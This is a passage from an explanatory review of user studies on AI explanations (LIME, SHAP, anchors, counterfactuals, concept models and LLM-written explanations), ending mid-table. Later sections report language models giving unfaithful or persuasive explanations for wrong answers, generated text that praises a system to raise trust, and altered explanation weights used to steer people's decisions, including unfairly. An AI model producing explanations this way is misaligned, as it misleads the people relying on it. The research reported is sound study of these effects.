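A value of 0.10 means 10 percentage points of accuracy. The deception figures agree with the original results comparing people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer.

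The original accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much room for improvement each task left, though this calculation is separate from the reanalysis's estimates. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, so guessing scored 50%. The classifier used only the review text and was right 87% of the time, so *R*(*X*) must be around 87% or higher, and the theoretic value around 37 points or more. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 61.9%. They could have scored about 25 points higher by copying the AI every time.

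In the sentiment task, by contrast, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence were already 89% accurate on beer reviews, so an explanation could add at most 11 percentage points. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, so copying it every time would have lowered their score. Any further gain had to come from better judgement about individual reviews, and none of the explanations improved that judgement much.

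In the deception task, most of the heatmap's measured benefit looks like extra deference to a good model. Highlighting randomly chosen words produced about 70% of the gain from the real heatmap, even though random words reveal almost nothing about why the model gave its answer. Lai and Tan found that random highlighting made people follow the AI more often. With the real heatmap, people followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews and were correct on 72.5%. Anyone who followed an 87% accurate model that often, regardless of whether it was right, would be correct on about 71%.

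Under the framework, this counts as a real improvement, and for this model it was one. But a positive behavioural value does not show that people understood the reviews better. Comparing the real explanation with a meaningless one tests this more directly, and here the difference was only 3 points.

The hotel-review data did not include the explanations that participants saw, so the reanalysis team recreated them from the original instructions. For both tasks, the team estimated what an ideal agent could achieve from grouped signals, while participants had read the full text. People could therefore, in principle, beat these estimated ceilings. This does not affect the behavioural values, because they come from people's actual decisions.

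### The task sets the room before anyone chooses a technique

The theoretic value, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), depends on how strongly the features predict the outcome, how common each outcome is and how the task scores each action. Hullman calls this upper bound "a property of the task, not the specific method". The formula does not contain *Z*, so swapping anchors for heatmaps does not change the value.

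Changing only the utility function can make it impossible for an explanation to improve a decision. Suppose the four cases in the earlier example are patients, "yes" means that a patient is ill, and the decision is whether to treat. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 1, and failing to treat an ill one carries a loss of 10. Even in case 4, where the chance of illness is only 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 with treatment and 1 without it, so the best policy is to treat everyone. The features added 25 points when the score was accuracy, but now neither they nor an explanation of them can improve the decisions of someone who already treats everyone. An experiment on this task would find no benefit, however good the explanation technique was.

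The theoretic value also depends on the distribution of cases. If every case resembled cases 2 and 3, an ideal agent would score 60% with the features and 50% without them, so the theoretic value would fall from 25 percentage points to 10.

Guo and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the theoretic value before recruiting anyone, then collecting some unaided decisions to estimate the human-complementary value, and running the full experiment only if both values are large enough. These checks need past cases with reliable outcomes and an agreed way of scoring decisions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions have neither, such as whether to invest in a start-up unlike any before it. The theoretic value also cannot rank explanation techniques, because it is the same for all of them. *R*(*Z*) should not be used to rank them instead, because the label in the worked example had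 no value on its own but could still raise a person's accuracy by 7.5 points.

In both the Census and COMPAS tasks, each answer was right half the time, so the models' accuracy puts the theoretic value at about 34 points or more on Census and 19 or more on COMPAS. People in the AI-only groups had already achieved some of this possible improvement. On Census they scored about 14 points below the model, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain why anchors added so little. On COMPAS they scored only about 5 points below the model, so a gain larger than that would have required people to beat the model on average.

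## How the explanation technique changes the result

The task limits how much an explanation could improve a decision, but some explanation techniques may bring people closer to that limit than others. Because the techniques compute different things about the same prediction, a loan officer who sees a list of weights learns something different from one who sees a rule or a few past cases.

### One loan application, seven explanations

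Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and recommends rejection when the risk is above 50%. The estimate depends only on whether the applicant earns less than $40,000 a year and whether they missed a payment in the past year. The loan officer also sees the purpose of the loan, which the model doesn't use. The table gives the model's estimates for the four kinds of applicant, which are equally common.

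| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 10% | 30% |
| Lower income | 20% | 80% |

This applicant has a lower income and a missed payment, so the model estimates a risk of 80% and recommends rejection.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which can explain a single prediction of any classifier. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula *g* to the model's outputs *f*. The fit minimises

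sum over copies *z* of closeness(*z*) × ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) )²

so copies that resemble the original case count for more. LIME also limits the number of features in the formula to keep the list short. In the paper's example, a doctor sees that a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and that the absence of fatigue counts against it.

In the loan case, suppose LIME uses a narrow neighbourhood, in which almost only the applicant and copies that differ in one input count. The formula then has to match risks of 80% for the applicant, 30% for the copy with a higher income and 20% for the copy with no missed payment. This gives lower income a weight of 50 points and the missed payment 60. If copies that differ in both inputs count equally, the weights fall to 30 and 40. The officer sees only one of these pairs and cannot tell how wide a neighbourhood LIME used. The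 formula is also unreliable for applicants further from the original. With the narrow neighbourhood, it gives an applicant with a higher income and no missed payment a risk of minus 30%.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the weight of feature *i* as

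φ*ᵢ* = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The SHAP value of feature *i* is therefore the average change in the prediction when *i* becomes known, taken over all orderings.

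Two features can be ordered in only two ways. The average risk is 35% across all applicants, 50% for those with a lower income, 55% for those with a missed payment and 80% for those with both.

| Order | Added by lower income | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income known first | 50 − 35 = 15 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Missed payment known first | 80 − 55 = 25 | 55 − 35 = 20 |
| SHAP value (average) | 20 | 25 |

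The two values add up to 45 points, the gap between the average risk of 35% and this applicant's 80%. The purpose of the loan gets zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once, including that the weights must account for the whole prediction. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its closeness weights, so LIME and SHAP are closely related even though their numbers differ.

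Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weights with an if-then rule. A rule counts as an anchor for case *x* if

P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | the rule holds for *z* ) ≥ τ

where *z* is a random case and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. This probability is the rule's precision. "Missed payment" is not an anchor for the loan applicant, because the model recommends rejecting only half of the people who missed a payment. "Lower income and missed payment" has a precision of 100%, whatever the loan is for. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to cut continuous inputs such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no rule at all if the required precision is too strict.

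A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would reverse the recommendation. For this applicant, a higher income would do so by lowering the risk to 30%, and a clean payment record would do so by lowering it to 20%. Both explanations are correct, but an officer who sees only one may conclude that the other input did not matter. To pick the smaller change, the designer must decide how many dollars of income equal one missed payment.

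Example-based explanations need a measure of similarity to find the past applicants closest to the current one. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over a picture or text. If the model's input were a scanned bank statement, the map might shade the line with the missed payment. One way to compute the map is to take the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the prediction.

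Concept explanations usually require a different kind of model. A concept bottleneck model first scores human-defined concepts, such as "irregular income", then computes its answer from those scores alone. In some systems, users can change a score and see how the answer changes.

| Technique | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| LIME | Missed payment +60, lower income +50 |
| SHAP | Average risk 35%, missed payment +25, lower income +20 |
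| Anchor | If income is below $40,000 and a payment was missed, reject |
| Counterfactual | With no missed payment, the recommendation would be to approve |
| Similar examples | Five similar past applicants, four of whom defaulted |
| Saliency map | The bank statement with one line shaded |
| Concepts | Irregular income 0.9, heavy borrowing 0.7 |

Only the past applicants come with real outcomes, so only they give the officer direct evidence about whether similar applicants default. The officer could also check the concept scores against the bank statement. The other five explanations describe how the model behaves and would look much the same if its 80% estimate were badly wrong.

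### Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction

Different attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently even when all of them are accurate. For example, a model might add 10 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each $1,000 of debt. For an applicant with two missed payments and $50,000 of debt, the gradient is 10 for missed payments and 1 for debt. Some methods multiply the gradient by the applicant's values, which gives 20 for missed payments and 50 for debt. SHAP compares the applicant with the average. If the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments and $45,000 of debt, the SHAP values are 15 and 5. Debt ranks above missed payments only when the gradient is multiplied by the applicant's values.

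Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. Nearly all of them thought feature weights could not be compared across methods, since each method has its own scale. They considered two methods to disagree when the methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs.

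The team then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both explanations.

| Data and model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | Ranking of all seven features | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negatively correlated rankings for some defendants |
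| News sentences, LSTM (a neural network for text) | Top 11 words in the same position | Agreement below 10% for most pairs |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 (an image classifier) | LIME and SHAP, ranking of regions | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | Two gradient methods, ranking of pixels | Correlation of 0.001 |

Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features, which may explain why LIME and SHAP agreed so well on photographs. Both worked with a few outlined regions, whereas the gradient methods ranked every pixel. Feature agreement on COMPAS needs careful interpretation because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two lists of five drawn at random from those seven would share 71% of their features on average.

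Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanations disagree more for complex models because such models are harder to approximate. But part of the disagreement probably arises because the methods define importance differently. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input and integrated gradients, which both take account of the input's own value, also agreed strongly with each other. The two pairs disagreed strongly, as we would expect from the debt example even if the model were perfectly linear.

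A single method can also be unstable. LIME fits its explanations to randomly altered copies of the input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this process has several sources of uncertainty. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models in a way that controls how much explanation methods disagree. This spares users from conflicting explanations, but two explanations can agree without either being useful for a decision.

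In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient × input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which does not protect them from a misconception they share with the model. The paper also reports that, when 14 people described how they resolve disagreements in their own work, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no method at all.

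None of this measured decisions. If people barely use the details of an explanation, it may not matter much which method produced them.

### Comparing techniques on the same task

In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the gains from highlighted words and from similar reviews differed by 2 points, less than the gap between real and random highlighting.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a decision aid for managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither technique improved their decisions compared with no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice.

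Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) made a wider comparison in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 286 online workers short stories about imaginary people and asked multiple-choice questions about them. A simulated robot suggested an answer to each question, with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including convincing ones for the wrong suggestions, so the study tested the form of the explanations, not the software that would normally produce them. In the main part of the study, the robot was wrong on five of 14 questions.

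Silva and colleagues found that participants rated some explanation techniques as much easier to understand and use than others. On a 30-item questionnaire, counterfactuals averaged 177 points and a table of probabilities 145, compared with 158 for no explanation. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or how often they followed the robot. The paper describes compliance as nearly constant across techniques.

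About 36 people per group is too few to support a statement that strong. If scores varied by about 12 points from person to person, which would be typical of such a short test, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. The results make very large differences between techniques unlikely, but a difference the size of the explanation effect on plates of food could easily have gone undetected.

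*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that the technique matters. In the experiment, 179 people, many of them students or researchers, judged four loan applications based on records from a Dutch bank, with some invented applicant details added. Their AI advice came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and was right on two applications and wrong on the other two. Participants answered once after seeing the AI's recommendation and again after seeing an explanation from LIME, an anchor or a counterfactual. Half were told that the AI was 96% accurate and half that it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same.

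| Technique | Correct answers out of 4, told 96% | Correct answers out of 4, told 63% |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.14 → 2.21 | 2.13 → 2.45 |
| Anchor | 2.27 → 2.23 | 2.39 → 2.52 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 2.39 → 2.84 |

Counterfactuals produced the only significant improvement, and it came mainly from participants who had been told the AI was less accurate. Chae and colleagues suggest that these people examined the explanations more critically, which is plausible because people who expect mistakes have more reason to look for them.

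The experiment by Chae and colleagues is weak evidence that counterfactuals work better than the other techniques. They tested the change from the first answer to the second within each group, but did not compare the techniques with each other. Averaged over both accuracy labels, the gain was 0.31 answers with counterfactuals, about 0.20 with LIME and about 0.05 with anchors. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes gives a margin of error of about 0.3 answers for the difference between any two techniques, so counterfactuals were not significantly better than either alternative. The evidence that counterfactuals helped one accuracy group more than the other is no stronger, since the gains differed by 0.30 answers with a margin of error of nearly 0.4. No group answered twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

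The most important number in the table is also inconsistent with another reported figure. After seeing counterfactuals, participants in the 63% group reportedly agreed with the AI on an average of 3.48 of the four applications. Only two of the AI's recommendations were right, so participants must have followed at least 1.48 wrong ones on average and given at most 2.52 correct answers, but the paper reports 2.84. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the main finding depends on them.

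As in earlier studies, participants' satisfaction ratings were a poor predictor of how much an explanation helped them. Participants were most satisfied with the anchors, which barely changed their accuracy, and least satisfied with the counterfactuals.

### Technique, display and amount of information

Experiments that seem to compare explanation techniques often change other things too. A list of LIME weights and a sentence naming the most important input may come from the same calculation but look different. Adding a saliency map to a list of concepts introduces a new technique and also gives people more information. If the accuracy of people's decisions changes, the cause could be the technique, the display or the amount of information.

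Silva and colleagues tried to examine the effect of display separately. One group saw the probability of each answer in a table, and another read a sentence giving the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer. The sentence scored 166 on the questionnaire and the table scored 145, a difference about as large as that between counterfactuals and no explanation. This suggests that wording alone can change ratings as much as changing the technique does. However, people may trust a panel of experts more than a machine's probabilities, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording.

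In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) varied how much information participants received. In their main study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model that processed images of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some participants saw only a suggested move, and others also saw the concepts. A third set could change the concept scores with sliders, and a fourth had saliency maps as well. Half the participants had a model that was 98.9% accurate in tests, and half had one that was 81.3% accurate. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

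| What participants saw | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders (did not use / used them) | 86.6% / 83.8% | 75.7% / 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and maps (did not use / used sliders) | 83.4% / 83.4% | 83.5% / 86.6% |

Adding the concepts raised accuracy by 6.4 points with the better model and 3.3 with the worse one. The AI-only groups used the same models with the concepts hidden, so this difference is an effect of the explanations. The statistical evidence for it is weak, however. Furby and colleagues report p = 0.042 from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Agreement with the model also rose by 4.7 points with the better model and 3.5 with the worse one, so much of the gain may come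 from participants deferring to the model more.

More information did not consistently help. With the better model, people who saw only the concepts did better than those who also had sliders and maps, but with the worse model the concepts-only group mostly did worse. Each group had only 13 people. Participants also chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may already have been more careful players.

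A second study, with 12 doctors and trainees who diagnosed skin conditions, also compared different amounts of information. The six who had concepts and sliders were right on 75.0% of images, and the six who also had saliency maps were right on 81.7%. The difference was not significant, even in a one-tailed test. Everyone had explanations, so the study cannot show whether having them was better than having none.

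Researchers can also change only the values of the weights, keeping their number and the technique's appearance the same. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did this on four tasks. People used predictions from random forests to judge incomes and reoffending, and predictions from BERT, a language model, to judge whether texts were biased or toxic. Li and Yin first trained a small neural network to predict how people respond to different weights, then used it to find weights that would steer people towards a target answer. The target came from a method that combines the AI's prediction with an independent human judgement and is usually more accurate than either.

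On three of the four tasks, people who saw these altered weights made more accurate decisions than people who saw real LIME or SHAP weights. The exception was toxicity, where accuracy was already above 80%. Participants did not rate the altered weights as less transparent or useful. When Li and Yin chose weights to steer people against particular groups, participants' decisions became less fair, and their ratings again did not change.

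This is good evidence that people respond to the weights themselves. But the improved weights were hints about the answer and no longer showed why the model made its prediction. The experiment also had no AI-only condition, so it cannot show whether the real LIME and SHAP weights helped.

### Does the explanation have to fit the task?

Information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why experiments comparing tables with graphs had produced conflicting results. According to the theory, people solve a problem faster and more accurately when the information is presented in a form that suits the task. Someone looking up last March's sales does better with a table, while someone checking whether sales are growing faster than costs does better with a graph. When the form doesn't suit the task, people have to convert the information in their heads, which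 takes effort and causes mistakes.

The theory implies that no explanation technique is best for every task. An anchor suits the task of predicting a model's next output because it is a rule that gives the conditions under which the output will stay the same. That would explain why anchors helped people predict a model's output in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues but produced no clear gain when people judged incomes and reoffending. Van der Waa and colleagues similarly found that rules improved understanding but not decisions.

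The blackjack results are also compatible with the theory. A player choosing a move needs to know the total of the hand and the dealer's card, and the concepts supply both. A saliency map shows which part of the card image affected the model, and a player has little use for that. Yet players with the less accurate model did at least as well with the maps as without them.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. Silva and colleagues tested very different forms of explanation on the same questions and found no detectable difference in accuracy, although some forms should have fitted better than others. The random highlighting on hotel reviews had the same form as the real highlighting, so fit could in principle explain why it helped, but a simpler explanation is that people deferred more to the AI.

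The theory is too easy to apply after the fact. If counterfactuals did help with the loan applications, one could say they fit the task because they show how close an applicant is to approval. But if anchors had done better, one could have said they fit because lenders are used to working with rules.

Testing whether results depend on the fit between technique and task takes at least two techniques and two tasks, with a prediction made in advance about which technique will suit which task. The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues comes closest, because its two techniques worked equally well for predicting the AI's decisions but not for catching its mistakes. Researchers could run such a test by asking loan officers to decide on applications and to advise rejected applicants on what to change. Counterfactuals should work better for the advice, and past cases with known outcomes for the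 decisions. If one technique were better at both, fit could not be the main reason for the difference between them.

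## Explanations written by language models

LIME, SHAP and anchors each calculate an explanation by a fixed procedure. A designer can instead ask a large language model such as GPT-4o for the reasons behind an answer, and the model writes them in ordinary sentences.

### What changes when a model writes its own explanation

Suppose a language model recommends rejecting the loan applicant with a lower income and a missed payment. Its explanation might be that low earners have little left over for emergencies, and that people who miss one payment often miss another. A loan officer could follow this without any training. SHAP could not produce such an explanation, because its weights show only how much each input moved the prediction.

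A language model's written explanation is less closely tied to its answer than SHAP values are to a model's predictions. A formula derives SHAP values from the predictions, so different predictions would give different values. A written explanation is more output from the language model, and it may not describe the process that produced the answer. Researchers call explanations that do describe this process faithful. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation may still be unfaithful, which can give people unjustified confidence in the answer.

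Asking a language model for an explanation can even change its answer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 60 short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The model labelled each extract once with a one-sentence explanation and once with three bullet points, and the two labels differed for eight extracts.

A language model's explanation can also include facts that are not on the screen, drawn from its training or from documents it has retrieved. This limits the theoretical result that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who has both. The proof still applies to a language model given only what is on the screen, but the ideal agent must already know everything relevant that the model learnt in training. The proof does not apply if the model retrieves documents that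 the person cannot see. The null results for anchors on tables of personal data are therefore a poor guide to the effects of generated text, which can contain facts that people did not know, as well as false claims.

SHAP lists the inputs that count for and against a prediction, but a written explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer. Often the same evidence would also support the other answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a social media post whose writer is "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could accurately point out the post's neatly balanced emotions, which suggest that an AI wrote it, or its informal, emotive words, which suggest that a person did.

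### Persuading and informing

An explanation informs people if it helps them tell right advice from wrong, and persuades them if it makes them follow the advice more often, whether or not the advice is right. A well-written explanation could do both.

The distinction matters more for generated text than for a list of weights, because a fluent model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer. As in earlier research, a study needs an AI-only condition and separate results for right and wrong advice. Only one of four experiments published in 2026, a study of fact-checking, has both.

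### Longer explanations and changes of mind

Wang and colleagues used their news extracts to test how people respond to longer explanations. In August 2024, 124 American workers on Mechanical Turk each labelled three extracts and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and answered again. Half got the one-sentence explanations, which averaged 25 words, and the other half got the bullet points, which averaged 54.

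The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that AllSides, a media-rating organisation, assigns to each publisher. They call these ratings "reference labels" because readers can reasonably disagree about whether an article is biased.

| | One sentence | Three bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 14 of 186 | 37 of 186 |
| Initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's label | 10 of 68 | 32 of 76 |
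| Changes from a wrong label to the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Changes from the reference label to a wrong one | 5 | 14 |

("Wrong" here means only that the label differed from the reference.)

Participants changed 51 of their 372 decisions. The odds of a change were about three times as high for those with the longer explanations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.5). In both groups, as many changes gained a match with the reference label as lost one. Participants matched the label 47% of the time both before and after they saw the AI's answer, while their agreement with the AI rose from 61% to 72%. Their confidence rose by almost the same amount whether or not the AI's label matched the reference.

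GPT-4o's advice persuaded people but was no more accurate than they were. It matched the reference labels only 49% of the time, so people gained about as much from its good advice as they lost from its bad advice. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that if GPT-4o had been right on 80% of the extracts and people had reacted in the same way, the group with bullet points would have become about 7 percentage points more accurate. The experiment would then have seemed to show that AI advice with a detailed explanation helps people judge the news.

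No group saw the label alone, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have switched without an explanation. It also cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of reasons. The eight extracts with two different AI labels are a smaller problem, because the difference between the groups remained when Wang and colleagues left those extracts out.

The subjectivity of the task does not fully explain the lack of improvement either. Two trained researchers who labelled the same extracts matched the reference labels on 90% and 82% of them, so the text contained information that most participants missed and that the explanations did not help them find.

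### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite studies in which free-text explanations misled people into wrong conclusions, including an early fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). The experiment in *Show me the evidence* did not find that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers.

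In one study, 208 online participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a true-or-false verdict and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. They could also open the two documents on which the model had based each verdict. One group saw nothing more, which makes it an AI-only condition. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. For example, the model judged false the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The verdict explanation quoted a document saying that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim.

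For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. In early trials, the team had instead asked people whether each claim was true, but those people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The final version also gave participants five minutes per claim.

The AI was right on half of the claims. In the last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, a decision is suitable if the person used a correct prediction or declined to use a wrong one.

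| What participants saw | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Both figures rose slightly with the explanation of the verdict, as they would if it persuaded people, and fell with the explanation of uncertainty. Neither explanation made people noticeably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Yet participants rated both as more helpful than the verdict alone, so the old warning against relying on ratings still applies.

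The experiment is weaker counter-evidence than it first appears. Each person judged only four wrong predictions, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with people using wrong predictions slightly less often after reading an explanation of the verdict, or up to about 12 points more often. A more capable model might also write more convincing defences of its mistakes, and some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

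Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence documents protected people from misleading explanations. This is plausible, since almost everyone opened at least some of the documents. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. But all three groups had the documents, so the experiment did not test the idea. Testing it would require another set of groups without them.

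In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who read explanations checked less of the evidence but made about equally suitable decisions. This could save fact-checkers some work, but it could also be risky if an explanation misquotes a document that nobody opens.

### Text added to explanation charts

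Language models can also explain the output of older techniques. Many people find SHAP charts hard to read, and a few sentences on what the colours and bars mean might help. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 online participants in August 2026. Each participant saw seven explanation charts, including SHAP charts, LIME charts and heatmaps, once with and once without accompanying text by GPT-5.6 Sol.

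With the text, participants' average agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose most among people with the least experience of explainable AI, who presumably had the most trouble reading the charts.

Participants did not make decisions with the charts or take a test of their understanding. The results therefore cannot show whether the text made anyone more accurate, or even more likely to agree with the AI. They also cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

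Some of the gain may have come from praise for the charts in the text rather than from explaining them. One chart was a heatmap over a picture of a circuit board, marking where a model had detected a possible fault. The text explained the colours and which part of the board to inspect, but it also said that such heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to include such improvements where available. This gives people a reason to trust the system even if they still cannot read the heatmap. Truss and colleagues found that higher trust went together with higher perceived understanding, but the praise could have raised both ratings. Testing a version of the text without the praise would show how much of the gain came from explaining the chart.

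### Hints trained on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. People had to judge whether a short social media post was written by a person or by AI. The human posts were written on Reddit before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each. The explanations were short lists of hints, each beginning with "Look for". The team left out verdicts to keep people from simply accepting them.

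The team first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 unpaid volunteers, who saw hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They too often mistook AI posts for human ones, possibly because the hints tended to highlight informal, human-sounding features whether a person or an AI had written the post.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a volunteer's answer from the post and the hints. It predicted 71% of decisions correctly, compared with 61% for a version that saw only the post, so the hints clearly affected what people answered. This network then served as a stand-in for people while another language model, Qwen 3.6, learnt to write better hints. If *q* is the predicted probability that a person who reads the hints will answer correctly, the model received the reward

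max( 1 + log *q*, −5 )

with small deductions for length and for straying too far from the original model. The logarithm makes hints that are likely to mislead people especially costly.

For the final test, 693 new volunteers made 7,455 decisions about posts that the model had not seen in training. The team randomly assigned them to hints from four versions of Qwen 3.6, each trained for a different goal. The percentages below are estimates of people's accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

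| Goal of the training | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by a language model playing a person | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Hints that a language model judge prefers | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

People were more accurate overall with hints from the model trained on people's decisions than with each of the three alternatives. The advantage was 12 to 16 points on AI posts but only 5 to 9 points on human posts, where only the difference from the judge's preferred hints was significant. In two of the three comparisons, the advantage was significantly larger on AI posts than on human posts. Because accuracy was higher on both kinds of post, the hints did more than make people answer "AI" more often.

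The hints that the language model judge preferred led to the lowest accuracy, so its preferences predicted accuracy as poorly here as people's ratings have elsewhere.

Accuracy rose in this experiment, but it is unclear whether the hints taught people anything about the posts. A language model can often distinguish AI writing from human writing, and the wording of its hints can reveal its classification. In the first set of decisions, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints used words that suggest AI, such as "polished" or "balanced", but only 37.3% when the hints used words that suggest a person, such as "typo" or "awkward". With the trained hints, people recognised 63.0% of AI posts before statistical adjustment. Hints whose wording always suggested the correct answer could therefore produce roughly this result even if readers responded only to the tone. The comparison is rough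 because different posts received different hints.

The same question applies to Li and Yin's altered feature weights. Shu and colleagues also gave every group hints, so the trained hints may only have removed the harm caused by bad ones.

The most useful missing comparison is between showing people the hints and showing them the model's verdict. The version of the model trained to give correct verdicts was right on 85.7% of posts when tested alone, so anyone who copied its answers would have been about 20 percentage points more accurate than the average reader of the best hints. Researchers could test whether hints can inform people as well as steer them by having people practise with the hints and then judge new posts without help.

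## How the dataset changes the result

Researchers can change the explanation technique and keep the questions the same. Changing the dataset also changes the questions, the model and its mistakes, and how much people know about the subject. Any of these differences could explain why AI advice helped participants on Census but not on COMPAS. Researchers have examined several of them more closely in other experiments.

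### The gap between human and AI accuracy

An explanation that merely persuades people does more good when the AI is much better than they are. Suppose it leads them to hand over an extra share *d* of their decisions to the AI, without any sense of which ones the AI gets right. Their accuracy then changes by

*d* × (AI accuracy − their own accuracy)

If people hand over an extra 10% of their decisions to an AI that is 36 percentage points more accurate than they are, their accuracy rises by 3.6 points. If the AI is only 2 points more accurate, their accuracy rises by 0.2 points, which is too little for any experiment of ordinary size to detect.

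Results from five tasks only partly fit this formula. In the first three tasks in the table, the explanation effect shrinks as the gap narrows. In the last two, the effect is negative, and it is lower on COMPAS than on beer reviews even though COMPAS has the wider gap.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Gap | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 36 points | +10 points |
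| Judging the fat in a plate of food | 46% | 75% | 29 points | +6 points |
| Guessing incomes (Census) | 64% | 84% | 20 points | +3 points |
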